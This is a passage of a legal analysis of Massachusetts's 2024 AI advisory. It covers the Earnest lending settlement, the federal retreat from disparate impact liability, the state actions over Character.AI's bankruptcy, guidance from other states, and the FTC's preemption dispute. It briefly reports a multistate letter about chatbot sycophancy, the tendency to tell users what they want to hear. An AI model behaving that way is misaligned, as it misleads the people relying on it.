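Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of state or federal law, and no judge tested the evidence. The payment is also hard to interpret because the office did not say how many applicants were affected. It alleged a violation "each time" Earnest used the Cohort Default Rate. At $5,000 per violation, 500 applications would be enough to reach $2.5 million.

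In court, a claim over Earnest's use of the Cohort Default Rate might have been too late. Massachusetts law gives plaintiffs, including the attorney general, four years to bring most consumer protection claims, and Earnest had stopped using the rate nearly eight years before the settlement. The office would have needed an answer to that objection, such as an earlier agreement to pause the deadline.

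The settlement is weak evidence that the advisory changed anyone's behavior. All the conduct that the office dated ended before the advisory was issued in April 2024, so Earnest could not have learned from the advisory that this conduct was unlawful. The settlement document does not cite the advisory, but the Massachusetts Attorney General's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), mentions it.

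Part of the settlement's definition of an AI model closely follows the one the advisory took from President Biden's order, but the settlement's definition begins more broadly, with "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest used for automated underwriting decisions. The breadth mattered because the refinancing model that used the Cohort Default Rate began as a scorecard. People chose its variables and weights based on what they thought would predict default, and a spreadsheet could do the arithmetic. The case shows that the office will pursue automated lending under existing law, but it shows little about how the office would prove discrimination by a machine-learning model whose variables nobody chose by hand.

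The most novel claim in the Earnest settlement is that failing to test a model is itself an unfair or deceptive practice. The office reasoned that Earnest had mentioned its underwriting technology in advertising, and that consumers reasonably expected it to have safeguards against unlawful lending. The advisory treats untested claims as misrepresentations but does not list a failure to test for disparate impact. A lender whose untested model treated every group alike would have a good argument that it harmed nobody, though other lenders may prefer to test their models rather than rely on that argument. *No AI Law?* (2025), by the lawyer Mark Metrey, describes the settlement as a roadmap for how regulators expect lenders to govern automated systems.

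### The federal retreat on disparate impact

The federal basis for part of the case has since weakened. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The change took effect on July 21. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, and Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that most commenters, including state attorneys general, opposed the rule. The bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

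The CFPB maintains that ECOA never covered disparate impact. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not agree. Until they rule, a state that alleges disparate impact under ECOA has to argue against the federal regulation that once supported such claims.

| Allegation against Earnest | Legal basis | A similar claim after July 2026 |
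|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent decisions by underwriters | Chapter 93A alone | Unaffected |
| Cohort Default Rate | ECOA and Chapter 93A | ECOA claim much weaker; separate Chapter 93A claim remains |
| Automatic refusal without a green card | ECOA and Chapter 93A | ECOA claim weaker without proof of intent; separate Chapter 93A claim remains |
| Inaccurate refusal notices | ECOA and Chapter 93A | Unaffected, because the rule did not change the notice duty |
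| Failure to test models | Chapter 93A alone | Still available, but a lender can argue that federal law no longer calls for such tests |

The office alleged that each practice was unfair or deceptive in its own right, in addition to any breach of ECOA. Courts applying Chapter 93A must consider the FTC's interpretations of unfairness, not the CFPB's, so the CFPB's new rule does not directly change what the statute means. But no Massachusetts appellate court appears to have decided whether a lending model's disparate impact is unfair under Chapter 93A when ECOA permits it.

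Where Chapter 151B covers the transaction, it gives the state a second way to bring disparate impact claims, because the *Lopez* court based disparate impact liability on state law, which a federal agency cannot repeal. The Earnest settlement does not cite the chapter, so it did not test this part of the advisory. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, since liability continues under the federal Fair Housing Act and many state laws.

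The advisory also relied on a federal statute that lets state attorneys general enforce some federal consumer laws directly. In May 2025 the CFPB rescinded its interpretive rule on that power (RegReport, *CFPB rescinds interpretive rule on states enforcement of CFPA*, 2025), but the statute remains in force. The office did not need the statute against Earnest because it brought every claim under Chapter 93A and used the breaches of ECOA as evidence of unfairness or deception.

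### Chatbots and the Character.AI bankruptcy

The office's later work on AI has mostly concerned chatbots. In December 2025, Campbell and three other attorneys general led a multistate letter to AI companies about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The states asked the companies to commit to changes by January 16, 2026, according to the Connecticut Attorney General. The copy the Iowa Attorney General published is addressed to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies.

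Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and therapists. Massachusetts and other states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to sell its assets. On October 14, Campbell joined a notice asking the bankruptcy court to protect children and consumers in any sale, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The 40 attorneys general who filed the notice reserved the right to challenge a sale, and their investigation had identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

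A notice of this kind makes no accusation that a judge must decide. A coalition of 42 attorneys general, which did not include Massachusetts, went further on November 23, when it objected to the sale of chat histories from more than 21 million U.S. accounts. The coalition argued that the service appeared to violate state laws on unfair and deceptive practices, and noted that Character.AI had promised users not to sell their personal information for money, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

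Most of these chats would fall outside the narrow definition in Chapter 93H, however intimate they are, but a broken promise about selling data is an ordinary case of deception under Chapter 93A. The states won one safeguard when the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to examine the sale, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. On December 2 the company named a winning bidder for the platform and valued the offer at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). A court hearing on the sale was still due that month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

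Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case by a state. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October under their consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) does not list Massachusetts among them. Campbell's office appears to have completed a Chapter 93A case about AI against only one company, Earnest.

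Private plaintiffs may get a ruling before the Attorney General does. In a proposed class action in Massachusetts federal court, gamblers accuse the betting company DraftKings of using AI to identify customers who tend to lose and sending them promotions to keep them betting, according to Law360's *DraftKings Uses AI To Exploit Losing Bettors, Suit Alleges*. If the plaintiffs rely on Chapter 93A, a judge may have to decide whether it is unfair to use AI to find and exploit a customer's weakness.

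## How have businesses, advocates, other states and the federal government responded?

Campbell's office included seven supportive statements in the press release announcing the advisory, which NCLC republished. None came from a company that develops AI. The office chose these statements, so they cannot show how opinion was divided.

Jim Rooney, president of the Greater Boston Chamber of Commerce, welcomed guidance that would help businesses use AI and follow state law "in a predictable fashion". Most advocates stressed AI's harms. Shennan Kavanagh of the National Consumer Law Center, which works for low-income consumers, called AI models a "black box" that stands between people and housing, credit and public benefits. Todd Kaplan of Greater Boston Legal Services complained that automated decisions often misjudge whether his clients would repay a loan or be responsible tenants. Ivan Espinoza-Madrigal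 of Lawyers for Civil Rights objected to face recognition that doesn't work for Black people. Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, warned of violations of workers' rights.

The advisory can address only some of these concerns. Chapter 93A usually does not cover disputes between workers and their employers, and a public agency deciding who receives benefits is usually not engaged in trade or commerce. The office did not mention face recognition. Kaplan's complaint fits the advisory best, because lenders and landlords are in commerce and the companies that sell them scoring tools make claims about accuracy.

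### The law firms' readings and the lack of criticism

The advisory appears to be the first such guidance from a state attorney general, as Orrick claimed in 2024, but the FTC, the CFPB and two other federal agencies had jointly stated in April 2023 that existing law covers automated systems. The National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Says Consumer Protection, Civil Rights, and Data Privacy Laws Apply* found "not much surprising here", since Biden's executive order and FTC guidance had raised many of the same issues, but considered it helpful that the office had clarified how specific state rules apply.

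Independent criticism of the advisory is hard to find, perhaps because it creates no duty and so gives businesses little to oppose. A critic could argue that it is vague. Rooney hoped for predictability, but the office didn't say how many errors are too many when it told suppliers to make sure their systems perform as intended. A critic could also object that the office published its reading of the law without first holding a hearing or asking businesses to comment.

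The objection about procedure is fairly weak as long as the document remains an opinion. The attorney general could have sued without publishing anything, which would have given businesses less warning. The objection becomes stronger if the office uses its reading of the law to obtain settlements, because a company that settles to avoid the cost of a trial never learns whether a judge would agree with that reading.

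Businesses can also use this kind of guidance to argue against new laws. When Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, issued a similar memorandum in February 2026, the state's main business association, CBIA, welcomed it for that reason. In *AG Confirms Existing State Laws Cover AI Use* (2026), CBIA's Chris Davis cited Tong as confirming that existing laws provide "meaningful protections" and warned that further AI rules would burden small employers without legal staff. Tong, however, wanted more legislation to protect families.

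### Guidance in four other states

Oregon issued guidance in December 2024, New Jersey and California in January 2025, and Connecticut in February 2026. All four took the same basic position as Massachusetts, that AI does not excuse a business from existing law. Connecticut's memorandum is also only an opinion, which Attorney General Tong described as "neither binding nor precedential", according to the National Law Review's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2026). Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) predicted that attorneys general would use consumer protection law to fill the gap as the Trump administration rolled back Biden's AI policies.

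The guidance differs mainly because the states' laws differ, and the largest gap is in privacy. Massachusetts had no general consumer privacy statute in April 2024, so Campbell's office could discuss little beyond data security and breach notices. Oregon has one, and the Oregon Department of Justice's *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's ...* (2024) explains that developers must disclose when they train AI on personal data and must get explicit consent before training on sensitive data. A company cannot make earlier data collection lawful by quietly rewriting its terms of use. If a person withdraws consent, the company must stop processing the data within 15 days.

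Since July 1, 2026, Connecticut's privacy law has required covered businesses to state in their privacy notices whether they collect, use or sell personal data to train large language models. Tong's office also expects a company that buys a dataset to make sure that the Connecticut consumers in it received proper notice, according to Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026). Consumers keep their privacy rights after a developer has put their data into a model, although deleting the data is then difficult.

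Oregon's consumer protection examples are more concrete than those in Massachusetts. A developer may break the law if it knows, or has reason to know, that its product regularly generates false information and does not tell buyers. Oregon therefore addressed directly the chatbot errors that Campbell's office left to general rules on defects and warranties. The Oregon Department of Justice also warned against:

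- fake product reviews and celebrity endorsements generated by AI;
- "flash sale" messages when the same discount is available all year;
- automated pricing that charges excessive amounts for essentials during a declared emergency;
- AI voices in robocalls that misrepresent who is calling or why.

Oregon's definition of AI is less careful. In a footnote, the department described AI as new products that pass the Turing test, a test of whether a machine's behavior can be distinguished from a person's. A model that scores mortgage applications would fail because it cannot hold a conversation, yet the department used such a model as an example of discrimination. Like Massachusetts's definition, Oregon's probably has no legal effect.

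New Jersey Attorney General Matt Platkin issued narrower guidance on the state's Law Against Discrimination. It covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, and makes clear that a business can be liable for a discriminatory tool that another company built. This helps rejected tenants, who may never learn which vendor supplied the landlord's software.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, published two advisories on the same day. The general one covers consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy, and lists several recent California statutes written specifically for AI. The other applies existing law to health care, including the use of AI to override doctors' decisions, according to *Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Law to AI in Healthcare* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Connecticut also covered competition,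 warning businesses not to use AI to fix prices, divide markets or rig bids with competitors.

### Did the other states borrow from Massachusetts?

The order of events does not show that Massachusetts influenced other states. The law firm Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) calls Connecticut "simply the latest state" to apply existing law to AI and notes Massachusetts's similar message, but does not suggest that one led to the other. The wording of the states' documents is better evidence of influence, and Oregon's is the closest to Massachusetts's.

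| Subject | Massachusetts, April 2024 | Oregon, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Excuses that do not work | "novelty, complexity and claimed inscrutability" | "novelty or complexity" |
| What the consumer statute covers | "marketing, sale and use" | "marketing, sale, or use" |
| A false claim about a system | "functionality that it does not possess" | "functionality that it does not possess" |
| Who has duties | "developers, suppliers, and users" | "Developers, suppliers, and users" |
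| Discrimination | "discriminatory inputs" and "discriminatory results" | "discriminatory inputs or produce biased outcomes" |

The first two phrases come from the same sentence in each document, and both sentences then refer to the "reach" of the state's consumer statute. Any one match could be a coincidence, but five in two short documents make it very likely that Oregon's lawyers worked from the advisory, although they did not cite it. Oregon's "or" in the last row also avoids the gap left by "and" in the Massachusetts version.

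Both states could have drawn on the same federal sources. The 2023 joint statement by the four federal agencies made much the same point, that a lender cannot defend a violation by arguing that its technology is too complex, opaque or new. This could explain why both states had the idea, but not why they expressed it in nearly the same sentence.

Shared sources are a more plausible explanation for California. Bonta's list of false claims resembles Campbell's. It includes claims that a system has an ability it lacks, that it runs entirely on AI when people do some of the work, and that it is free from bias. His footnote on scope is also similar. But in a February 2023 blog post, which the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office cited, the FTC had already asked companies whether they were exaggerating what their AI products could do or promising that they worked better than products without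 AI. Bonta's staff may have used the Massachusetts advisory, the FTC's post or both.

Connecticut's memorandum seems closer to California's. *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, quotes Tong listing tenant screening, credit and loan decisions, and targeted advertising as common uses of AI. Bonta had given a similar list, so any influence from Massachusetts was probably indirect. New Jersey's guidance concerns a different kind of statute, and its subject gives no reason to suspect borrowing.

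Even Oregon's copying of the advisory's wording shows only that Oregon's drafters found it useful. The state might have issued guidance anyway, since many regulators were making the same point by the end of 2024.

The eight states' October 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI do not show the advisory's influence either, because attorneys general were using general consumer protection laws against technology companies before Campbell published it. Many of them sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users. Buchalter noted that in 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with a company over allegedly misleading claims about the accuracy of its generative AI product for health care. The Texas attorney general relied on the state's ordinary consumer statute in that case, which came before the Earnest settlement.

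### The FTC's argument for preemption

While states were applying existing law to AI, the Trump administration argued that federal law displaces some state AI rules. Congress can expressly preempt state law, and courts can find implied preemption when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when a state law obstructs a federal law's purpose.

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, it directed the FTC to explain when the FTC Act preempts state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order gave the agency 90 days, but the FTC did not publish its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) until July. The FTC (2026) announced that the commissioners had voted 2-0 to seek comments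 on it.

The FTC argues that AI companies state or imply that their systems aim to give the best answer they can, and that consumers rely on this. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, may therefore be deceiving consumers in violation of section 5 of the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) describes the target as outputs distorted toward undisclosed objectives rather than those users request or reasonably expect.

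According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, the FTC then applied this to state law. It reasoned that a state requirement that a company deceive its customers "obviously conflicts" with section 5, and that federal law impliedly preempts the requirement to the extent of the conflict. The FTC gave Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act as its example, and asserted that the law "appears to coerce companies" into changing their models' outputs to suit the state's ideology.

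Colorado's legislature passed the original act in 2024. The state repealed it and enacted an amended version on May 14, 2026, seven weeks before the FTC's proposal. The agency acknowledged the change but still relied on the example.

### The states' reply

On July 31, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including those of Oregon, New Jersey, California and Connecticut, filed a comment. They agreed with the FTC that companies should be held accountable for their promises about their models, but disagreed with it about how models work and about its power over state law.

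The states argued that no model is neutral to begin with. Companies choose the training data, adjust the model afterward and block some answers, such as help with building weapons of mass destruction. Training data can also be biased, so correcting for bias can make a model more accurate. The states cited a genetic risk tool that worked less well for non-White patients because it was trained mostly on data from one racial group.

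The states added that consumers expect products to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. Several of their examples came from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had settled with a company whose software automatically rejected older job applicants, and in February 2026 the Justice Department settled with one whose AI-generated job advertisements excluded U.S. workers. The states cited the Earnest settlement as another example and called the lender's technology "discriminatory", although Earnest had denied the allegation. They cited the advisory to support their statement that developers, suppliers and users must all obey the law.

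The states were wrong to claim that none of these adjustments makes a model less accurate. A lender that stops using a variable that predicts default may predict defaults slightly less well, even if it has good legal reasons to drop the variable. But the FTC has to show that the loss of accuracy misleads consumers, not just that it exists.

The states pointed out that the FTC had conceded that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. They relied on *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that a federal agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress gave it. They also cited *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), in which the Court reasoned that when Congress defines how far a statute preempts state law, it implies that the statute preempts nothing more.

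*Louisiana* is more useful than *Cipollone*, whose inference depends on Congress having written a preemption clause. Section 5 has no such clause, and the lack of one does not rule out implied preemption, the only kind the FTC asserted. *Louisiana* bears directly on whether the agency can displace state law by issuing a policy statement. The FTC could answer that it is only describing an existing conflict, but then a court would have to find the conflict for itself.

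A court might not find a conflict between state and federal law, because the FTC's theory depends on a company keeping changes to its model secret. A company that adjusts its model to comply with a state discrimination law can usually disclose the change, and so obey the state without deceiving anyone. The FTC would have a better case against a state law that required a company to give false answers and forbade it to disclose that it was doing so.

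The National Consumer Law Center, which had endorsed the advisory in 2024, also urged the FTC to abandon the proposal. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, it accused the agency of falsely treating any attempt to correct bias as ideological. The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final statement by early December 2026.

### What the dispute means for Massachusetts

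Most of the advisory would still hold even if courts accepted the FTC's argument. Bans on false advertising and defective products do not require a company to change truthful outputs, and the FTC enforces similar rules. The discrimination section is more open to challenge, because a company may have to adjust a model to avoid disparate impact under Chapter 151B. Still, a rejected rental applicant has not bought the landlord's screening model and may not know it exists, so it is hard to see how making the model less discriminatory would deceive the applicant.

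The FTC's statement could matter in Massachusetts even without preempting state law. If it is adopted, a defendant in a Chapter 93A case could cite it as persuasive evidence of what is deceptive. It might help AI companies most in disputes over false outputs. The FTC took the position that these "hallucinations" do not in themselves violate section 5, because they result from the limits of the technology. The attorneys general warned against such a broad rule because developers may eventually be able to design systems that prevent these errors. A vendor that promised accuracy would have trouble using the FTC's position as a defense, because the promise itself could be deceptive.

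The Massachusetts Senate has considered a 2026 proposal that would go beyond existing law by requiring reviews of catastrophic risk from AI, a subject the advisory did not address. The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. Such a statute would be an obvious target for a federal law preempting state AI rules, but the FTC's deception theory would hardly apply to it, because a company can review a model's dangers without changing the model's answers.
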